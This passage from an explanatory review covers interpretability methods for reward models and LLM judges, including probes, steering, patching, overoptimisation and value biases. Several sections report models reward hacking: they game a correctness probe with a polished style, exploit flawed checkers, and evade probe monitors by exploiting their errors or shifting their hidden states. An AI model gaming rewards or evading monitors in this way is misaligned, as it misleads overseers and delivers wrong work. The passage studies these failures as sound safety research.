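Emneby and colleagues tested this on the birth years of famous people in Llama 2 7B. They took one person's hidden state, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the other person's. The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, but editing along its direction left the squared error unchanged at 13.7. The error fell to 7.1 with a probe that had a large penalty, and to 6.4 with a direction trained directly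 on the effects of edits.

They chose the penalty that made the edits work best, which favours the penalised probe, and they measured the fit on the training data. But the same thing happened in a small transformer where they had every possible input up to a certain length, so overfitting to a sample can't be the whole explanation. A failed edit may therefore mean that the model uses the information but the probe has the wrong direction for it.

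### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state. If the score rises as the multiple grows, the later layers respond to that direction.

Nadaf did this in Skywork with vectors for six concepts, derived from contrasting texts. Adding one unit of "confidence" raised the score by 0.77, and adding one unit of "hedging" raised it by 0.71. Since the two concepts are near opposites, the vectors probably also contain something else that raises the score. Skywork scored confident texts lower than less confident ones, though Nadaf compared only two pairs.

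The score rose in almost perfectly straight lines. Nadaf interprets this as a sign that the model represents these concepts linearly, at least locally, but because the reward head is linear, the lines would also be straight if the added vector reached it almost unchanged, whatever the vector represented. In that case, we would expect the slope to be roughly proportional to the cosine similarity between the concept's vector and the head, and for all six concepts it was between 2.8 and 2.95 times that similarity.

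Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that matched a behaviour and one that didn't, and the steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states for the two answers. Steering worked on average for many behaviours, but on some questions it pushed the model away from the intended answer.

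Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the hidden states for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the steering vector. Suppose half of the differences are (1, 0.2) and half are (−1, 0.2). The larger components cancel, leaving an average of (0, 0.2).

Braun suggests that the model represents the unreliable behaviours nonlinearly, so no single vector approximates them well. The results fit this, but we would also expect them if the set of questions mixed several behaviours, each with its own direction. Even when hidden states overlap along the average difference, a linear probe with other weights may separate them, so unreliable steering doesn't rule out a good probe.

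Reliable steering also doesn't show which direction the model itself uses. Braun made steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore examines whether a successful vector recreates a state the model naturally uses.

### Copying from another run

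Patching uses values that the model computed itself. Suppose the first winter poem scored 1.8 and the second scored 1.1. A researcher copies one layer's output from the run on the first poem into the run on the second. If the second poem's score rises to 1.6, the patch has closed 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of the gap. This tests whether the layer's output is enough to raise the score. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the first poem's high score depends on that output.

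The copied vector contains everything the layer added, so a successful patch shows where the relevant information is but not what it is. Copying only the component along one direction, as Emneby and colleagues did, is more specific. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining tests. The evidence is strong if patching restores a behaviour, removal destroys it, and both results hold on new examples.

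### Large contributions with small effects

A reward model's score is a sum of contributions from its layers. Nadaf tested whether the largest contributions are also the most important by patching all 64 attention and feed-forward parts of Skywork and ArmoRM. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a part's contribution and the effect of patching it.

| Kind of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
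|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the individual numbers mean little. Patching all the parts takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with ten seconds for computing the contributions.

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest contributions came from the feed-forward parts of the last three layers, with 5.6 from the last one. Patching these parts had almost no effect, and the largest effects came from patching the first two layers. For correctness, the largest effects came from patching attention in the middle layers.

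Nadaf attributes the small effects of patching late layers to redundancy, meaning that other parts compensate for the patched one. This can't explain the small effect of patching the last feed-forward part, because no later layer can compensate for it. Apart from the final normalisation, patching it changes the score by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. It may contribute about 5.6 to both, which would make it a large part of each score but irrelevant to the choice between them.

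Mukherjee and Sitaram made a similar comparison in 41 of the judges whose hidden states they had probed. The correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of disabling it was 0.31, and it was 0.32 for reward models. This is better evidence than Nadaf's negative averages because it covers many more models. Contributions seem to be weakly but positively related to effects. In the judges, contributions peaked around layer 30 and effects around layer 18.

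The main reason is that contributions leave out indirect effects. In the earlier example, a feed-forward layer gave a bonus to poems that both rhyme and are funny. If the reward head gives rhyme no weight, the part that detects rhyme contributes nothing to the score directly. But disabling that part would still remove the bonus from a funny rhyming poem. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 82% of the bias effect they measured was indirect in this sense.

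Disabling a few attention heads also shrank position bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Projecting out a length direction changed the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way. But removing the length bias didn't make the judges agree more with people. The length direction had influenced the verdicts, but removing it didn't make the judges use the better information that a probe could find.

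### Verdicts that form before a lens can read them

Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for the depth at which a judge's hidden state starts to determine its verdict. They ran each pair of answers in both orders and, at ten depths, copied the hidden state at the verdict's position from one run into the other. The shallowest depth at which this changed the verdict for more than half of the pairs had a median of 0.58 of the way through the model, whereas the logit lens first matched the final verdict at about 0.91. Copying the state changed verdicts at an earlier depth than the lens matched them in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The 0.58 is approximate because they tested only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge, but the difference between the two methods is large.

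So later layers can use information that a linear read-out can't yet recover. As with the reward lens, the preference may lie along a direction that the output weights miss but a fitted linear probe would find. Or the state may contain only the features that the verdict depends on, such as rhyme and humour in the example above, and later layers still have to combine them. In that case, no linear probe at that layer could reproduce the verdict exactly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

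If reward models resemble these judges, Skywork's preference probably also forms well before the reward lens shows it. But when judges graded single answers, patching showed the decision forming only at 0.9 to 1.0 of the model's depth, so the gap between when a preference forms and when the lens shows it depends on the task.

The depth at which a patch first changed a judge's verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe outperformed that judge. How early a patch can change a verdict seems to be separate from how well a probe can recover people's preferences.

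### A shared evaluator in judges

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link between a readable judgement and the model's own computation. It examines why a judge's verdict depends on the format it is asked to answer in. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

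In five models, researchers traced which connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers mattered when the model rated a text and when it chose a label for the same text. They call the connections that mattered for both the "latent evaluator". These lie mostly in the middle and later layers, and separate connections near the output handle ratings and labels. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections to their original values recovered nearly all of the rating signal.

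Setting the evaluator's outputs to zero ruined the ratings. That is weak evidence by itself, because disabling any large part of a model can ruin its answers. But in four of the five models, disabling the evaluator almost always harmed general knowledge less than disabling equally many random parts. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the evaluator and to about 20% without the random parts. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy fell from 79% to 18% without the evaluator and to 56% without the random parts, so its evaluator evidently has other functions too.

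They then copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that led to a rating of 5 into a prompt that would normally lead to a negative label. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the label became positive.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
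| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 4 | – | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5 |

Some of these figures come from 26 pairs or fewer. The transfer worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B but rarely in most other cases. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the connections near the output, because steering the same parts along a single direction still changed the answer. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might themselves depend on the format. If so, the two formats would share parts of the model but not a representation of the judgement.

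Feldhus and colleagues found the single direction through edits, without human labels, and then read it as a rating. In most cases, its rank correlation was within a few points of a supervised probe's. This connects what can be decoded from the model with what influences its output more directly than a probe alone can. But only RewardBench involves judging which answer is better, and the other tasks concern grammar, entailment, similarity and the sentiment of reviews.

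### States the model never reaches

An objection to all of these tests is that an edit can produce a hidden state that never occurs in an ordinary run, and the later layers may then behave in ways they normally don't. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns that breaking a behaviour with such an edit gives little evidence of which parts of the model normally produce it.

Nadaf's patches may be an example. Patching the first feed-forward layer in the helpfulness pair changed Skywork's score by 30.3, but the two answers in such pairs differed by only 6.4 on average. If the patch had only made the better answer look like the worse one, the change should have been about as large as that difference. More likely, the patched states mixed two different texts in a way the model never encounters.

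Even patching only the component along a probe's direction can mislead. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 2 for a good poem and 0 for a bad one, but the reward head ignores it. The second is 0 for every poem, and the head gives it a weight of 1. Both poems therefore score 0. A probe with equal weights on both numbers separates the poems perfectly. Copying the component along the probe's direction from the good poem to the bad one changes the bad poem's state from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and raises its score to 1. The patch seems to show that the model uses the direction, although the model gave both poems the same score before the patch. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this kind of misleading patching result an "interpretability illusion".

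Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size helps rule out general damage, but it might miss this illusion because a random direction would usually have much less effect. A better check is whether the patched state resembles ordinary ones. In the example, no real poem has a 1 as its second number. Nadaf's software flags patched states that are far from those of ordinary texts, using a check based on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

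### From influence to use

Mukherjee and Sitaram claim that what their probe reads can be decoded from their judges' hidden states and can influence the verdicts, but not that the judges use it. To show use, a researcher could copy only the component the probe reads from a judge's run on one real answer into its run on another, and check whether the verdict changes as the difference between the answers predicts. Removing the component should also make the judge worse at telling the answers apart. Both results should hold for new pairs of answers, and neither intervention should push the hidden states outside their normal range.

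A probe can grade texts even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. An editor who wants to sort short stories needs only a probe that agrees with her choices on new stories and doesn't rely on shortcuts. But if a developer claims that a reward model preferred a story because it was original, a probe that detects originality in the hidden state isn't enough evidence. The model may have represented the story's originality but scored the story for its length.

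## What happens when a model is trained against a probe

The editor who sorts stories with a probe leaves the stories unchanged. If a developer instead trains a language model to write stories that the probe scores highly, training makes whatever raises the score more common, whether or not it improves the story. Even a probe that ranks nearly all existing stories correctly can have errors that those stories rarely reveal, and the model can learn to write stories that the probe wrongly scores highly.

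Such an error can be large. In the earlier ridge regression example, the probe fitted without a penalty had a weight of 0.25 on a useful direction and 10 on a nearly constant one. Ordinary texts typically vary by 2 along the useful direction, which changes the score by 0.5, and by 0.01 along the other, which changes it by 0.1. The mistaken weight therefore has little effect on how the probe ranks ordinary texts. But if a model learns to move its hidden states by 1, its score rises by 0.25 along the useful direction and by 10 along the useless one. Penalising large weights removes this incentive, but it doesn't help with a feature like length, which varies a lot and often accompanies better texts in the data.

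*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the problem more generally for linear rewards. It assumes the true reward depends on only a few directions in the hidden state, and that the learned reward is right about those. All the error then comes from the other directions, which matter only for unfamiliar answers. Real reward models also make mistakes on familiar answers, but the assumption explains why a test on familiar answers can miss the errors that training exploits.

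### A score that rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

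They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero at the start of training and grows as the model's probabilities for different answers move away from their original values. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, reaches a peak and falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

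Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the KL divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy is then expected to score 1 above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the expected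 gold score still rises with the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want, since the gold model's choices are correct by definition.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. When quality was measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

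Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gain in gold score is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, while M comparisons provide information about at most 2M of them. The smaller of these numbers limits the gain, so a developer who wants to make good use of twice the divergence needs roughly the square of the amount of data.

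They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, which rises by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. We can't use the formula to calculate how much optimisation against a probe is safe, because the theory assumes that the scores of different answers are independent. A probe's scores aren't independent, because it generalises between answers that share features.

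### A correctness probe as a selector and as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course report, compares several uses of the same probe. In its task, Countdown, a model must combine three or four numbers into an equation that gives a target. A program, the verifier, checks the equation exactly and gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one, and 0 for anything else.

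After Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained for 100 steps with the verifier as the reward, a linear probe fitted to the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether its answer would be correct. The probe's AUC on new problems was 0.982, compared with 0.974 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score out of 16 raised the smaller model's accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. On the half of the problems where the probe was most confident, accuracy was 98%.

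They then used the probe's score as the only reward. One run started from the model already trained with the verifier, and the other from an earlier version trained only on example solutions. They tested this only on the smaller model.

| Step | Probe score, verifier-trained start | Verifier score | Probe score, earlier start | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
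| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

On new problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second. In the examples used to fit the probe, the reasoning before correct answers tended to have a certain orderly style. The probe's score partly reflected that style, so training on the score also rewarded the style. Before this training, 12.5% of wrong answers showed many signs of the style. After the second run, all of them did, and the style's correlation with correctness had dropped from 0.32 to 0.03.

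Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that training made the probe's direction affect the model's answers. Before training, adding that direction to the hidden state had no more effect on accuracy than adding a random one. After training, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction and 17.0% with a random one. This evidence is weak because the test used only about 97 problems, so the difference has a standard error of about 6 points. Accuracy without any edit was 23.7%, so most of the difference came from the random direction lowering accuracy.

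### Why access to the gradient matters

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

advantage of an answer = its reward − baseline

The baseline is usually the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. Suppose there are two answers, a plain correct one with a probe score of 0.6 and a polished wrong one with 0.9. If the probe score is the reward, their advantages are 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

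Yeung and Ramaswamy propose keeping the verifier as the reward and using the probe only for the baseline. If the verifier gives the correct answer 1 and the wrong answer 0, their advantages become 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so the update favours the correct answer. An answer's own probe score no longer appears in its advantage, so raising that score doesn't increase the advantage.

The other answers' probe scores do appear, but they have no effect on the average update. If π(y) is the probability of answer y and B is the baseline, the baseline's average contribution is proportional to

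sum over y of π(y) × B × (gradient of log π(y)) = B × gradient of (sum over y of π(y)) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. The baseline can only change how noisy the updates are. "Access to the gradient" therefore means that an answer's probe score affects whether training makes that answer more likely. Their case for the baseline is theoretical, since they wrote the code but never ran the comparison. It also requires another reward, which Countdown has and a poem doesn't.

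Two compromise runs combined the probe with the verifier. In one, the reward was the verifier's score times the probe's, so a wrong answer could never receive a reward above 0.1. In the other, the probe selected four of every eight answers for training, and the verifier supplied the reward. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1% and 59.8%, respectively, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training with the verifier, but neither gain was statistically clear with one answer counted per problem.

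Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the less influence a probe has on the gradient, the better the result. But both compromises kept the verifier in the reward, while the runs that collapsed had no verifier. Their experiments don't show whether limiting the probe's influence would be enough without an exact check.

### Reward models on a frozen model's features

*SparseRM*, the reward model built from sparse autoencoder features, puts much less pressure on its scores. It selects the 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the 128 that are active more often in rejected answers. It then measures how far the frozen model's hidden state extends along the direction of each feature, and a small neural network turns these measurements into a score. This network has 0.13 million trainable parameters, while the other reward models in the comparison have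 39 to 108 million.

The developers used it to filter pairs of answers written by a language model. One answer in each pair was intended to be better, and they discarded any pair in which the intended better answer scored lower. They then trained the language model directly on the remaining pairs. On a safety test, the trained Gemma-2-9B model reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% without filtering.

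A version that read the whole hidden state predicted the safety labels slightly better (94.7% accuracy against 94.4%), but training with it as the filter gave only 78.7%. *SparseRM* attributes this to the selected features changing less between the labelled data and the model's own answers. That would be useful in training, but the 1.2-point difference in results after training is small for a test of about 1,000 examples. Random directions also predicted the safety labels with 93.0% accuracy, so the choice of features mattered less than one might expect. Nobody in this study trained a model to maximise the score directly, so we don't know how well the score would hold up under that training.

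### Probe scores as rewards and penalties

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, made a probe part of the reward. They fitted a linear probe to find signs of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in a reward model's hidden states, and penalised those signs. Optimising against the new reward reduced sycophancy in several open models. Such a penalty has to distinguish flattery from justified agreement, which proved difficult in the projection experiments on reward models.

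Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and estimates which are false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and two more probes score the retractions and corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for these probes and could search the web when it checked claims. Scoring with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring with Gemini.

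The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, while 35 came from the way corrections placed in the text improved what the model wrote next, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The system also picked the best of 32 proposed corrections. Even without reinforcement learning, monitoring the original model and inserting its corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31%, which means much of the benefit came from reading the probes.

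Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by grades for legibility and for staying on topic, so that a correction that scored well only on the probe would get little reward. During training, they also ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could change the text that the probes scored but not how the frozen copy represented it.

### Two ways around a probe

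In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) show why the frozen copy matters. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. They trained Qwen3-4B on a coding task with such a flaw and penalised every answer that a probe flagged. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

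Wong and colleagues tested how the models avoided the penalty by running the probe on the same answers in both the original model and the trained one. A low score in both means the model found answers the probe would have misjudged from the start, while a low score only in the trained model means training changed the hidden states. In every run with a probe penalty, the models first exploited the probe's existing errors, and their hidden states shifted only after reward hacking had become common. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents the shift but leaves the original errors in place.

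Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which monitor would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Even at 70% accuracy, these monitors did at least as well as real probes and LLM judges of similar or higher accuracy. Their errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn, as it would with systematic errors. At 90% simulated accuracy, exploiting the flaw earned an expected reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

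Weak penalties didn't stop reward hacking, but with the strongest graded penalty, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers that scored well on the probe. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them kept the hidden states from shifting, though models still learned to exploit the probe's existing errors. Filtering with a probe, as in one of Yeung and Ramaswamy's compromises, is therefore safer than rewarding its score, but not safe in general.

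Wong and colleagues then combined three changes: they flagged more answers, added easier problems, and dropped flagged answers. In a medical chat task where the reward partly favoured agreeing with the patient, the original probe penalty had no effect on sycophancy. The improved version reduced sycophancy by 22.4 points, to the level seen when training without the flaw in the reward, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. In a task where models could gain reward by inventing biographical facts, the improved probe reduced reward hacking by only 9 points, compared with 86.2 points for an improved LLM judge. The probe had detected 68% of the cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged while the model was being trained.

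### When reading the output is enough

A probe that works during training may still be unnecessary. In a small informal experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems with a deliberately flawed answer checker. The model learned to exploit the flaw within about five training steps. A linear probe distinguished answers that exploited the flaw from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but a simple comparison of each answer with its prompt caught every case. Even using only the size of the number in the answer gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565.

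The researcher then changed the checker so that the same exploit would work only if the model disguised it as honest work. No disguised version became common, and the model got better at arithmetic instead. The experiment used one small model with a single run per setting, so larger models may behave differently. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check from the output, whereas no simple program can check whether a story is good.

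## From preference labels and goodness directions to value and meaning

A researcher has only readers' judgements as evidence of how good a story is, so a probe that scores stories is several steps removed from the story's worth. That worth influences a reader's judgement, the reader records the judgement as a label, a developer trains a reward model on many labels, and a researcher fits a probe to the model's hidden states. Each step loses information, and some steps add information unrelated to the story's worth.

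### From worth to probe

When a rater spends only a minute on the two winter poems, a poem that improves on a second reading is at a disadvantage, and so is one with allusions the rater doesn't recognise. The instructions matter too, since "choose the more helpful answer" is an odd standard for a poem.

The label records only the rater's choice, without the reasons for it or, as ArmoRM's developers noted, how much better one answer seemed. The reward model pools the choices of many raters, who often disagree. If 60% of them like rhyme and 40% dislike it, the model learns a mild preference for rhyme that may match nobody's taste. It also has to score texts unlike any the raters compared, and those scores can be badly wrong, as with the reward models that ranked creative writing in nearly the opposite order to experts. The probe can use only what is linearly accessible in the hidden states.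 Fitting it directly to labels bypasses the reward head, but the labels still lack whatever the raters missed or didn't record.

Some of these losses are reversible. Suppose a probe's scores have a correlation of a = 0.8 with readers' judgements, and the judgements have a correlation of b = 0.8 with worth. The correlation between the probe and worth can then be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = 0.64 ± 0.36

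which runs from 0.28 to 1. It is 0.64 if the probe's departures from the readers' judgements have nothing to do with worth. At the upper end, the probe differs from the readers exactly where they are mistaken, and at the lower end, its departures make their mistakes worse. A probe can therefore be a better guide than the labels it was fitted to. Random slips by individual raters mostly cancel out over thousands of labels, but mistakes that most raters share don't. A researcher can measure a but not b, because no dataset records worth.

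### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer, to find out what the models had learned from their labels. The vocabulary had about 128,000 tokens for the models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. Because the search covered every one-token answer, it was certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and most were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard.

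In the smallest Gemma-based model, variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" scored near the top, with "LOVE" at 4.56. "Massacres", "killers" and "ransomware" scored near the bottom, between −9.2 and −9.4, but so did "pathologist" and "blacks". Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically devalued references to certain identity groups, and they suspect harmlessness training as the cause. If so, the models learned a common kind of shortcut. Hateful answers often name these groups and raters reject hateful answers, so the names themselves come to predict rejection. Even if every rater judged correctly, the reward model would still have learned something false and offensive from their choices.

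More frequent tokens also tended to score higher, whether or not they were better answers. The models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but this reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, much as framing affects people's answers. The rankings partly agreed with human preferences from an independent website where visitors choose between people, things and concepts from Wikipedia. But they varied a great deal between reward models, even those from the same developer.

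Developers train reward models on full answers, so a single word is an unusual input, and a low score for "pathologist" may have little effect on the score of a paragraph about pathologists. However, Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer sequences. They used an optimisation method to find these sequences because trying every combination of tokens would take too long.

### Love and freedom

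One difference between the rankings could be traced to the base model. Two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. For the greatest thing ever, the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was part of a wider pattern.

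The same ten reward models scored 263 words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Psychologists had sorted the words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern achieving one's own goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties with other people.

For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

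The same difference appeared before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the words as answers. They found the difference both in the chat versions and in the versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward. So the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is, up to a constant and a scale, the reward that would turn one model into the other. On its own, this ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average probability:

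score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gives it 0.05, the score is 0.225 × 2.08 = 0.47. A junk token with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion has a larger ratio but a score of almost zero.

For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

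### Whether more preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two small chat models, using the same settings and data for both. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. About a third of the way through training, it stopped narrowing without having closed, and it remained until the end.

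With another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data made the gap smaller, and roughly 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to close most of it. The choice of dataset made little difference. But reward models based on Qwen, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other developers trained on more than 630,000 pairs also had a large gap, but their training included a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. The penalty may have preserved the base model's preferences too, so these two models don't show that ordinary training on that much data would leave a large gap.

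This difference isn't obviously an error in either model. Neither love nor freedom is the correct answer, and people's preferences between chatbot replies rarely depend on which of the two matters more. The labels leave such questions mostly open, so the reward model's answer comes largely from pretraining. Two reward models could agree with the raters on nearly every test pair and still rank love and freedom in opposite orders.

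Probes could have the same problem. Suppose an editor uses the same labels to fit one probe to a Llama-based model and another to a Gemma-based one. The probes might agree on all her test stories but disagree about a story in which a daughter leaves her family to start a business. The experiments measured scores for single words, so they can't show how large such a disagreement would be for a whole story.

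### A direction for wellbeing

If reward models get some of their preferences from pretraining, researchers should be able to find evaluative directions in language models that were never trained on preference labels. An early attempt used ETHICS, a dataset on moral concepts that includes about 23,000 pairs of everyday situations. For example, someone buys a toothbrush, and its bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. The label records which situation a typical person in the United States would find more pleasant.

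The researchers wrote a sentence claiming that one situation was better than the other, swapped the situations to make a second sentence, and took the difference between the model's vectors for the two sentences. Like Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes, their method used the direction in which these differences varied most and needed labels only to choose its sign. With text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model, this direction ranked 73.7% of test pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older language model fine-tuned on the whole training set, reached 74.6%. Describing each situation in a separate sentence gave an accuracy of at most 68.4%.

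The 73.7% is the best result from 14 models and seven ways of writing the prompt, and a prompt that helped one model could hurt another, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Still, it is surprisingly high for a single direction found almost without labels. Using more directions helped, but the gains levelled off between 10 and 50 directions.

This direction concerns how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, not how good the text describing it is. A dull advertisement for soft toothbrushes should therefore score higher on it than a fine poem about a funeral.

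### Task preferences that change with the persona

A probe's target can also come from the model's own choices, without human labels. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and let it choose which to do. They calculated a preference score for each task from many such choices, much as Bradley-Terry does for answers, and fitted a linear probe to predict these scores from the hidden state at the end of the task's description.

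The probe's predictions correlated with the preference scores at 0.87 on new tasks, and at 0.83 on tasks from a topic it hadn't been fitted to. The probe could still be relying on descriptions such as "this is a maths problem" if the model prefers maths tasks. Gilg and colleagues therefore distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones, which represent how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, a model can represent an ice cream as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative). If the context changes what the model prefers, an evaluative direction should change with it.

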